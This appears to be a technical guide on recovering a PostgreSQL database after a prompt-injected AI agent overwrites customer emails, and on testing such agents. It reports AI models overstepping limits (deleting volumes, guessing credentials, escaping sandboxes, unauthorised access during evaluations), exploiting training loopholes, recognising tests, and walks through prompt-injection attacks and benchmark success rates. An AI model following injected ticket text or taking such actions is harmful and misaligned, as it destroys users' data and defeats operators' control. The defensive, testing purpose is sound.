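If the company has only last night's backup, made at 02:00, it loses seven hours of changes by restoring it. PostgreSQL can get much closer to 09:00 by combining a backup with the write-ahead log, which Momjian, in *The Wonderful World of WAL*, describes as basically a change-log for the database. PostgreSQL records each change in this log before it alters the data files. After a crash, it repeats any logged changes that had not yet reached the files. An administrator can use the same log to rebuild the database as it stood at a chosen moment, which is called point-in-time recovery. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes the process, which has these main steps:

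1. The administrator turns on archiving. PostgreSQL writes the log in files of 16 megabytes each, and with archiving on, it copies every full file to other storage before reusing the space.
2. A program makes a base backup, which is a copy of all the database's files. The database keeps running and the files keep changing during the copy, so the copy is inconsistent until PostgreSQL replays the log over it.
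3. After the damage, the administrator puts the base backup on a server and specifies where the archived log is and when the replay should stop.
4. PostgreSQL repeats every logged change up to that moment, then pauses so that the administrator can look at the data.
5. If the data is right, the administrator ends the recovery and the database accepts writes again.

The archived log files have to form an unbroken sequence from the start of the base backup. If the archiving script reports success without copying a file, PostgreSQL reuses the original, and recovery from that backup can't continue past the missing file. If the script keeps failing, log files pile up on the server until the disk is full and the database shuts down. Somebody therefore needs to monitor the archiving.

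An administrator who restores the database to the wrong moment can try another. Each completed recovery starts a new "timeline", a separate series of log files, so it doesn't overwrite the original history.

PostgreSQL's point-in-time recovery can only restore the whole server. To get back one column, the administrator has to restore everything to a separate instance and copy the column back. The pg_dump program can save a single table, but PostgreSQL can't replay the write-ahead log on top of that file.

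### What is switched on by default

On a server that the company runs itself, point-in-time recovery doesn't work until somebody sets it up. These are PostgreSQL's defaults:

| Setting | Default | What it means after a bad write |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving (`archive_mode`) | Off | The company can't replay the log from a backup |
| Longest wait before archiving a part-filled file (`archive_timeout`) | No limit | On a quiet server, recent changes may stay unarchived for a long time |
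| Including the target in the recovery (`recovery_target_inclusive`) | On | If the administrator chooses the bad transaction as the target, the recovery repeats it |
| Action on reaching the target (`recovery_target_action`) | Pause | The administrator can check the data before going on |
| Logging of SQL statements (`log_statement`) | None | The server's message log doesn't show what the agent ran |

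Without archiving, the log is short-lived. PostgreSQL regularly runs a checkpoint, which ensures that logged changes have reached the data files, after which it can reuse older log files. According to Crunchy Data's *WAL Configuration*, a checkpoint starts every five minutes or when the log is about to exceed 1 gigabyte, whichever comes first. TrendAI estimates that log files on a busy server without archiving last from minutes to hours, so by 13:00 the company may have lost the ones from 09:00.

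Managed services, where a cloud provider runs the database, are usually better prepared. According to TrendAI, Amazon RDS and Google Cloud SQL typically archive the log by default and keep it for several days. TrendAI doesn't give exact periods, and customers can change them, so the company should check its own setting. It should also check whether deleting the database deletes the backups. When DataTalks.Club's database was deleted, the automatic backups that DataTalks.Club could see were deleted too.

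### How much data is lost and how long a restore takes

Administrators set separate targets for data loss and downtime. The recovery point objective is how much recent work the company is prepared to lose, measured in time. The recovery time objective is how long it is prepared to wait for the database to work again.

With only nightly backups, a company could lose up to a day's work when its server fails. If it also archives PostgreSQL's write-ahead log, it could lose only the changes that hadn't yet been archived. According to PostgreSQL's manual, it is reasonable to force a new log file about every minute so that recent changes get archived. Part-filled files are as large as full ones, so even a quiet server could produce about 23 gigabytes a day (1,440 files of 16 megabytes) before compression.

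That limit matters most when the company loses the whole server. After a destructive write, the server is usually still running and has its newest log files, so the loss depends on how long the damage went unnoticed. Restoring the whole database to its state just before 09:00 discards four hours of work, even if the company archives every minute.

Restore time depends on the size of the base backup and how much log PostgreSQL has to replay. PostgreSQL would replay seven hours of changes if it started from Tuesday's 02:00 backup, or 55 hours if the company made base backups only on Sundays at 02:00. More frequent base backups shorten the restore, but they don't reduce the data loss if the archive is complete.

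An incremental backup saves space by copying only what has changed since an earlier backup. Restoring one requires every earlier backup it builds on, and PostgreSQL doesn't keep track of which those are. Help Net Security's *PostgreSQL security update fixes 52 vulnerabilities, ends support for PostgreSQL 14* (2026) reports that the November updates fixed several bugs that could corrupt incremental backups. Companies that use incremental backups should install the update, make a new full backup and base later ones on it. A database with 50,000 customers is probably small enough to back up in full every night, which is simpler.

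### Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

The PocketOS founder believed he had lost his backups because they were on the volume that the agent deleted. A backup should be in separate storage, ideally in a different cloud account, and the agent's credentials should not work there. Any key that encrypts the backups needs the same protection, because the backups are unreadable without it.

The simplest archiving command in PostgreSQL's manual, which the manual presents only as an example, doesn't protect the archive from an agent that logs in as a database superuser. The command copies log files to a mounted folder, using the same operating-system account that runs the database server. It refuses to overwrite existing files, which protects the archive from an administrator's mistake. But anyone who controls that account can delete the files directly, and a database superuser can run commands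 as that account.

The company can protect its backups by using storage that lets the server add files but not change or delete them. Many storage services can also lock a file for a fixed period. Under the stricter form of lock, even the owner of the storage account can't delete the file early. The company pays for the storage until the lock expires. It also can't remove a former customer's details from a locked backup, so it needs a way to erase those details again after any restore.

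Both the lock and the retention period should last longer than damage could go unnoticed. Fourteen days is plenty if addresses are encrypted, because customers notice as soon as they try to log in, but not if a few hundred are replaced with plausible wrong ones. If the company writes to all its customers only once a quarter, such an error could go unnoticed for three months. The last good monthly backup could be another month older, so the company should keep monthly backups for at least four months.

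Adding a nightly export of customer numbers and email addresses takes little storage. At about 50 bytes per customer, each export for 50,000 customers is 2.5 megabytes, and a year of exports is under 1 gigabyte.

#### Why a replica isn't a backup

A replica, or standby, is a second server that continuously replays the first server's log. It can take over if the first server breaks, but it also repeats the destructive write, usually within seconds. Developers want replicas to be as current as possible. PostgreSQL 19, released on 19 November (PostgreSQL, 2026), supports "read-your-writes" consistency on standbys, so a program can rely on finding its own latest changes there.

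An administrator can set a replica to apply changes after a delay. With a six-hour delay, the company could pause the replica at 13:00 and read the old addresses from it. This would be quicker than restoring a base backup, but it wouldn't help with damage that the company discovered the next day.

### Signs of damage

The attack TrendAI demonstrated would have shown itself through failed logins, failed password resets and bounced mail. Staff could easily mistake these for a fault in the login page or the mail service, which might explain a delay until 13:00. Checks inside the database are more specific:

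```sql
-- Total rows updated in the customers table. Compare with the last check.
SELECT n_tup_upd FROM pg_stat_user_tables
WHERE schemaname = 'support' AND relname = 'customers';

-- Addresses that can't be real. The normal answer is 0.
SELECT count(*) FROM support.customers WHERE email NOT LIKE '%@%';

-- Extensions in use. Compare with the approved list.
SELECT extname FROM pg_extension;
```

After the encryption, the first query's total would rise by 50,000, the second query would return 50,000, and the third would list pgcrypto if the agent had just enabled it. An approved bulk write would also cause that rise in the total, so the alert should name the account and the time. If a program ran these checks every five minutes under an account the agent can't use, staff could learn of the damage by about 09:05.

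If an approved run changed all 50,000 addresses and made 300 of them wrong but plausible, none of the three queries would pick out those 300. If 2,500 customers log in each day, about 15 of them would have a wrong address, and their failed logins would look like typing mistakes.

### What to do, in order

1. Close the agent's database account and end its open connections.
2. Stop the schedule that starts the agent.
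3. Preserve the logs and backups before anything deletes them.
4. Find the first bad write and the text that prompted it.
5. Restore a backup to a separate server, stopping just before that write.
6. Repair only the damaged column.
7. Make sure that no agent reads the same text again.

Closing the account comes before any investigation, because the agent might start another run. Withdrawing the right to log in doesn't affect connections that are already open, so the administrator has to end those too:

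```sql
ALTER ROLE triage_agent NOLOGIN;
SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)
FROM pg_stat_activity WHERE usename = 'triage_agent';
```

If a bad write is still running, ending its connection rolls it back. The administrator should replace any password or token that the agent could have read.

#### Preserving the evidence

The write-ahead log is the most urgent thing to save if the company doesn't archive it. The administrator should copy the log files, the server's message log and the agent's record of its tool calls to storage that the agent can't reach, and suspend any job that deletes old backups. A new base backup of the damaged database is also worth making, because it contains the work people have done since 09:00, which the company will need if the repair goes wrong.

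#### Finding the first bad write

Every row in PostgreSQL carries the number of the transaction that wrote its current version. The administrator can therefore ask which transactions produced the unreadable addresses:

```sql
SELECT xmin, count(*)
FROM support.customers
WHERE email NOT LIKE '%@%'
GROUP BY xmin;
```

If almost all of the 49,970 rows that are still encrypted have the same transaction number, say 51733, a single transaction caused the damage. A few rows may have other numbers because somebody has since changed another field in them. If several numbers each appear on many rows, the agent worked in batches, and the recovery has to stop before the earliest batch.

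The agent's tool-call log should show which ticket it read just before the write. If there is no log, the administrator can check the tickets the agent handled shortly before 09:00. The attacker may have since deleted the ticket, but the restored copy will still contain it.

#### Restoring to a separate server

PostgreSQL's own recovery procedure begins by stopping the server and clearing its data folder. On a spare server, the company can skip that part and leave the live database running. The administrator unpacks the 02:00 base backup there, creates an empty file called `recovery.signal` in the data folder and adds these settings:

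```
restore_command = 'cp "/mnt/archive/%f" "%p"'
recovery_target_xid = '51733'
recovery_target_inclusive = off
recovery_target_action = 'pause'
archive_mode = off
```

The third line makes the recovery stop just before the bad transaction. The last line keeps the copy from adding files to the live archive. PostgreSQL's manual recommends choosing the stopping point by time because the right transaction number is usually hard to know, but here the damaged rows contain it.

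Once the recovery pauses, the administrator can read the copy and export all 50,000 addresses with their customer numbers.

#### Repairing the column

Back on the live database, the administrator loads the exported file and updates only the rows that are still encrypted:

```sql
BEGIN;
CREATE TEMP TABLE recovered (id bigint PRIMARY KEY, email text);
\copy recovered FROM 'emails_before.csv' WITH (FORMAT csv)

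UPDATE support.customers AS c
SET email = r.email
FROM recovered AS r
WHERE c.id = r.id
  AND c.email NOT LIKE '%@%';
-- This should report 49,970 rows. If so, COMMIT. If not, ROLLBACK.
```

The last condition leaves the 30 new addresses unchanged. It works because ciphertext contains no @ sign. If the agent had replaced the addresses with plausible wrong ones, the administrator would also need a list of the wrong values. The administrator can get this list from the paused copy by stopping it, moving the recovery target to just after the bad transaction, restarting the copy and exporting the column again. Any live address that still matches this second export needs repair.

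If customers who couldn't log in have registered again, the uniqueness rule can block this repair, just as it can block a reversal from a history table. The administrator has to leave those customers out of the repair and merge each customer's two accounts by hand. Staff should also resend the receipts and notifications that bounced.

#### Before the agent runs again

The administrator should move the hostile ticket to a place that no agent reads, and search for similar tickets. If the agent keeps notes between runs, those notes may also contain the ticket's instructions. The administrator should keep the old account closed and replace it with one that can change only priorities.

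### Restoring everything or repairing one column

The company could instead replace the live database with the recovered copy. Assuming that its 400 daily tickets arrive evenly over eight hours from 09:00, the two choices compare as follows:

| | Restore the whole database | Repair the email column |
|---|---|---|
| Old addresses recovered | 50,000 | 49,970 |
| New addresses entered since 09:00 | 30 lost | 30 kept |
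| Tickets filed since 09:00 | About 200 lost | All kept |
| Other changes since 09:00 | Lost | Kept |
| Service in the meantime | The database is offline during the switch | The database stays up, but logins by email fail until the repair |
| The agent's account | Open again, with its old rights | Stays closed |
| The hostile ticket | Back in the queue if it was waiting before 09:00 | Stays where the administrator moved it |

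The last two rows are easy to overlook. A base backup includes the server's accounts and their rights, so a full restore undoes the first step of the response. If someone then restarts the schedule, the agent could read the same ticket and encrypt the addresses again.

Repairing one column isn't much faster, because both choices need a restored copy. A faster option is the nightly export, from which the administrator could load the 02:00 addresses within minutes. Nearly all customers could then log in. The administrator could later use the restored copy to correct the few addresses that customers changed between 02:00 and 09:00.

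A full restore makes more sense when the agent has damaged many tables or deleted their structure, or when nobody can tell what it changed. The company can then recover the 200 tickets and the 30 addresses from its backup of the damaged database. That takes more work than moving one column the other way, because tickets are linked to customers, replies and other records.

### Looking for the key in the logs

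Unless a company has a good backup, the attacker's passphrase may be its only way to recover the encrypted addresses. According to PostgreSQL's manual, passwords for pgcrypto reach the server in clear text, so a log might have captured the one the agent used.

The write-ahead log holds changed data, not SQL statements, but it may still contain the passphrase. When the attacker filed the ticket, the database logged the new row, including its text. If the passphrase was in that text, an expert might be able to extract it even after the attacker deleted the ticket. Rouhaud's *Extracting SQL from WAL?* (2023) describes a similar recovery for a customer who had only the log files left from one server. Rouhaud modified PostgreSQL's log-reading program to save the inserted rows. The method depended on another copy of the data folder surviving, the tables' structure being unchanged, and the missing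 changes all being insertions. The surviving copy was essential because the log identifies a table by a file number instead of a name. Rouhaud calls the result a proof of concept.

The server's message log is a better place to look, but only if statement logging was already on. postgresqlco.nf, a guide to PostgreSQL's settings, recommends that most production systems log only changes to the database's structure. That setting would record the agent switching on pgcrypto but not the update with the passphrase. Fuller logging would also record the passphrase if the agent had written it into the statement, because PostgreSQL doesn't remove such values, as *All Your GUCs in a Row* explains.

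Full logging for every account would fill the log with customers' details and possibly other passwords. A superuser can turn it on for the agent's account alone:

```sql
ALTER ROLE triage_agent SET log_statement = 'all';
```

An ordinary account can't change PostgreSQL's log_statement setting, so a misled agent using one couldn't switch off the logging. But the log can still have gaps. In the mailing-list thread *Doc update proposal for the note on log_statement* (Bauman, 2025), a respondent agreed with Bauman's reading that a statement still runs if PostgreSQL can't log it, for example because the disk is full. A log entry also doesn't prove that the change committed, because PostgreSQL logs each statement as it starts.

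Some companies use pg_stat_statements, an extension that collects statistics about queries. It normally won't help with recovery, because it replaces the values in each statement with placeholders, according to PostgreSQL's *pg_stat_statements.c*. Rarely, the original values can remain if the extension discards an entry at the wrong moment, as Imseih explains in *Mention de-normalization of deallocated entries*.

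The agent's own record of tool calls is more likely to have the complete statement, and an email notification to support staff may have preserved the ticket's text. But even a complete record doesn't guarantee recovery. pgcrypto also supports public-key encryption, which uses one key to encrypt and another to decrypt, and the statement would contain only the encryption key. In the JADEPUFFER attack, the code generated a random key and never saved it.

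## Testing the safeguards before and after deployment

Grigorev blamed himself for not testing DataTalks.Club's backups before he needed them. A company can test its backups and other safeguards on a copy of its system that holds only invented data. These tests can show whether a database account is able to make a particular write, because the database either accepts it or refuses it. They can only estimate how often a model will attempt a destructive write, and the true rate may be high enough to matter even after a long run of tests without one.

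### Building the test copy

The copy needs the same tables, accounts and permissions as the live system. PostgreSQL's pg_dump program can export the tables and the permissions on them without any data. It doesn't export accounts, so the administrator exports those with pg_dumpall, leaving out the passwords, and then sets new ones. The hypothetical company then adds 50,000 invented customers and a year of invented tickets to the copy, so that restoring it takes about as long as restoring the live system.

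The test agent must not be able to reach real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes Claude models that reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a category of cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company's test agent needs to connect to the model's provider and to the copy of the database, and a stand-in program can collect any email it sends.

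The invented data should also look real, because customers named "Test User 1" to "Test User 50,000" would make the test easy to recognise. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

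### Checking the account's rights

The administrator can ask PostgreSQL what an account may do instead of guessing which writes to try. These queries check the triage agent's writing account, which should only be able to run the procedure that sets one priority:

```sql
-- Tables the account can write to directly. Expected: none.
SELECT oid::regclass
FROM pg_class
WHERE relkind IN ('r', 'p', 'v', 'f')
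  AND relnamespace NOT IN ('pg_catalog'::regnamespace,
                           'information_schema'::regnamespace)
  AND (has_any_column_privilege('triage_writer', oid, 'INSERT, UPDATE')
    OR has_table_privilege('triage_writer', oid, 'DELETE, TRUNCATE'));

-- Procedures that run with their owner's rights. Expected: set_priority.
SELECT oid::regprocedure
FROM pg_proc
WHERE prosecdef AND prorettype <> 'trigger'::regtype
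  AND has_function_privilege('triage_writer', oid, 'EXECUTE');

-- Roles the account belongs to. Expected: only itself.
SELECT rolname FROM pg_roles
WHERE pg_has_role('triage_writer', oid, 'MEMBER');

-- Can it create schemas or add trusted extensions? Expected: false.
SELECT has_database_privilege('triage_writer', current_database(), 'CREATE');
```

The tester should then log in as the agent and attempt a forbidden write:

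```sql
UPDATE support.customers SET email = 'test@example.com' WHERE false;
```

PostgreSQL should return a "permission denied" error. The statement's condition matches no rows, so it would change nothing even if the account had too many rights, and the administrator can safely repeat it on the live database. The tester should also call the procedure 61 times within one clock hour and check that the last call fails.

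One refusal is enough because PostgreSQL applies the same rule every time, whatever text the agent has read. The result holds until somebody changes the account's permissions, but it covers only that account. The agent may find other credentials, and recent models look for them. When Anthropic tested its models on desktop tasks that opened at a login screen, without giving them a password, every production Claude model tried to guess or otherwise obtain credentials in every run. The tester should therefore use harmless requests to try each credential found on the agent's machine against the live database and the backup storage.

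### Triggering the pause and timing a restore

Three tests cover the confirmation step:

- The everyday account tries to change 11 tickets in one statement. The database should cancel the change.
- The agent proposes the weekly update and nobody answers. No priority should change.
- A reviewer approves the update, but the tester changes one of its tickets before it runs. The approval program should ask again.

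These tests check the software, but not whether reviewers read the requests. To test that, the company can occasionally submit obviously wrong requests on the copy and count how many the reviewers reject.

To test the restore, a tester damages the email column in a copy of the database without warning, and a colleague who didn't set up the backups restores it by following the written instructions. The recovery time should be measured from the moment of damage, so that it includes the time taken to notice the problem. Because the company saved the copy's 50,000 invented addresses beforehand, it can compare all of them with the restored ones.

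This drill tests the procedure, but the backups of the live database could still be unreadable. The company should also regularly restore one of these backups, on a server with the same protection as the live database.

### Filing marker tickets

A tester can check whether the agent follows instructions in customer tickets by filing a ticket that tells it to make a harmless change, such as editing a separate dummy ticket. If the dummy ticket changes, the agent followed the instruction. The tester should also check the log of tool calls for attempted changes, because an attempt shows the same weakness in the model even if the database blocked it.

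The company should vary the markers and put them in every source the agent reads, including tool descriptions. After deployment, staff can occasionally submit a marker through the public form to test the live agent with its current model and settings.

| Test | Pass criterion | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Account rights | The database refuses every write outside the task | Every night, and after any change to accounts, tables or procedures |
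| Other credentials | None works on live data or backups | After any change to the agent's machine or its tools |
| Confirmation | No bulk write takes effect without a current approval | After any change to the approval program or the limits |
| Marker tickets | No run follows a marker in at least 300 varied runs | After any change to the model, instructions, tools or text sources |
| Restore | All the addresses match, within the company's time limit | Every quarter, and after any change to the database version or backups |

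The marker criterion is suitable only for an agent with rights so narrow that it could at worst set some wrong priorities. If the agent can overwrite the customer table, even a perfect marker score isn't enough to justify deploying it.

A change of model or settings is easy to miss. When a safety filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead. This happened in 23% of runs in one benchmark that Anthropic reports. Gray Swan, which ran the benchmark, also found that some of its earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had used extended reasoning because a default setting had changed. The company deploying the agent should therefore record which model answered each call and with what settings.

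A newer model can also find a way around safeguards that an older one missed. Anthropic had checked some of its training environments with less capable models, which failed to find loopholes that Mythos 5.1 later exploited. So if an agent passes its tests with an older model, the company still needs to repeat them with a newer one, even if it has changed nothing else.

### What 300 clean runs leave open

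A model can respond differently to the same ticket on different runs, so the company has to estimate how often it follows hostile text. If the agent's true failure rate were 1%, the chance that it would ignore the marker in all 300 runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. If it does ignore the marker in all 300, the company can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence.

At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 hostile tickets would succeed is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. More runs lower the limit:

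| Runs without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Chance that at least one of 100 hostile tickets succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The triage agent handles 400 tickets a day, so 300 runs are less than a day's work and 3,000 are about a week's. In one published result, The Decoder reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the same calculation shows that an attack success rate of up to 2.3% is still plausible.

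The arithmetic holds only if the runs are independent and real attacks resemble the tests. Repeating one text 300 times mostly tests that text. If the company runs 30 texts ten times each, and each text either always works or never does, it has in effect done only 30 trials, and the limit rises from 1% to 9.5%.

An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to work than the first. The company's marker tickets don't adapt. Even 30,000 clean runs would be weak evidence of safety against an attacker who found a kind of text that none of them contained.

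### From AgentDojo to trained attackers

Much of the public testing of agents for prompt injection builds on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark. AgentDojo gives an agent an ordinary task with simulated tools and plants a hostile instruction in something the agent reads. It then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. In the recorded runs that Waghmare and Sufi reused, Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out the attacker's task in 47 of 949 runs with a planted instruction, or about 5%.

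Gray Swan's newer benchmark takes its attacks from public competitions in which people try to mislead current models. The version Anthropic used in September 2026 has 37 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and operating a graphical interface. Gray Swan chose its 1,804 attacks because they worked on several models. The attackers' goals include stealing and destroying data.

A fixed collection of attacks can give false confidence, because a model may resist those and still fail against a new one. Gray Swan therefore also offers Shade, an automated attacker that it trains to improve its attacks. To test Anthropic's coding agents, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then made 200 attempts per scenario against newer ones.

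TrendAI ran 200 hostile texts on each of 13 models, 2,600 runs in total, to see whether an agent that processed passports would leak other customers' details. Most of the major developers had at least one model that leaked some data in response to at least one text. This does not show that leaks were frequent, because a model that leaked in only 0.5% of runs would have about a 63% chance of leaking at least once in 200. TrendAI does not present the result as a ranking of the models.

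### What current models achieve

Fable 5.1 had the best result on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark but did worse than Opus 5 against the trained attacker:

| Model | Fixed benchmark: attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Trained attacker: attempts that succeed | Trained attacker: scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |
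| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |

All the results above are with extended reasoning on and without Anthropic's extra filters for injected text. With the filters, the trained attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios. Its success rate against Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, was 0.3% even without the filters, so a company can't assume that the most capable model is also the most resistant.

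The contrast is especially large for coding. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 fixed attempts in 0.3% of coding cases, but 9.26% of the trained attacker's single attempts worked. The two tests used different scenarios, and Shade had practised on its own scenarios. Anthropic points out that a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with each attempt. Someone filing tickets at the hypothetical company would be in that position, though an insider or a patient outsider could learn more.

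As in the earlier Opus 4.5 results, attempts failed far more consistently in some scenarios than the average success rate would suggest. If every attempt against Opus 5 had an independent 2.68% chance of success, the chance of all 200 attempts failing in a given scenario would be only about 0.4%, but all 200 failed in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

The choice of attacks also changes the rate. Opus 5's rate on the fixed benchmark rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% by September, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and began to include answers from fallback models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a rate of 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the July version. OpenAI's own figure for indirect attacks on that model, from a different test, was 3.77%.

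Among models from other developers, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best in September, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. These comparisons come from Anthropic, which benefits from them, though Gray Swan ran the tests. They predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. Developers' own reports are hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services, and gave a robustness score instead of an attack success rate.

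Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. This makes Opus 5.5 a reasonable choice for an agent that reads strangers' text, but the company deploying the agent still needs to run its own marker tests, with its own instructions and tools.

### Destructive actions without an attacker

Published tests of accidental damage are harder to turn into a rate. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which one model put a second into simulated situations and a third scored the second model's behaviour. Some sessions continued from real ones in which a model had acted destructively or recklessly. Anthropic says the scores depend on which situations it chose, so they are useful mainly for comparing models.

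Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as "much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions". That is encouraging, given that Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. But a company can't use this comparison to work out how often an agent would damage the company's tables.

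Another test measured how often agents behave like the PocketOS agent, which used a token it had found. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weak sandbox, and they could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The improvement is large, but the last two models still used something they shouldn't have in about one task in 30. The rate should be lower in ordinary work, which rarely requires an escape.

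### Testing for silent overwriting

None of these tests measures how much data the owner recovers after an agent quietly replaces good values across a table with plausible wrong ones. Gray Swan's benchmark includes data destruction, but its published results give the number of successful attacks, not the number of damaged rows or the time until somebody notices. Waghmare and Sufi measured recovery, but only from changes they had scripted themselves in small files and databases.

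A company can test whether its staff would notice and repair bad writes by using a copy of its database that holds 50,000 invented customer addresses. A tester replaces 300 of the addresses with plausible wrong ones and corrects 30 others, as customers would. A script imitates 2,500 customer logins a day. The tester records how long the staff take to notice, how many of the 300 addresses they restore and whether the 30 corrections survive the repair. If nobody notices before the last backup with the correct addresses expires, the company needs to keep backups longer or add a check that compares new addresses with old ones.
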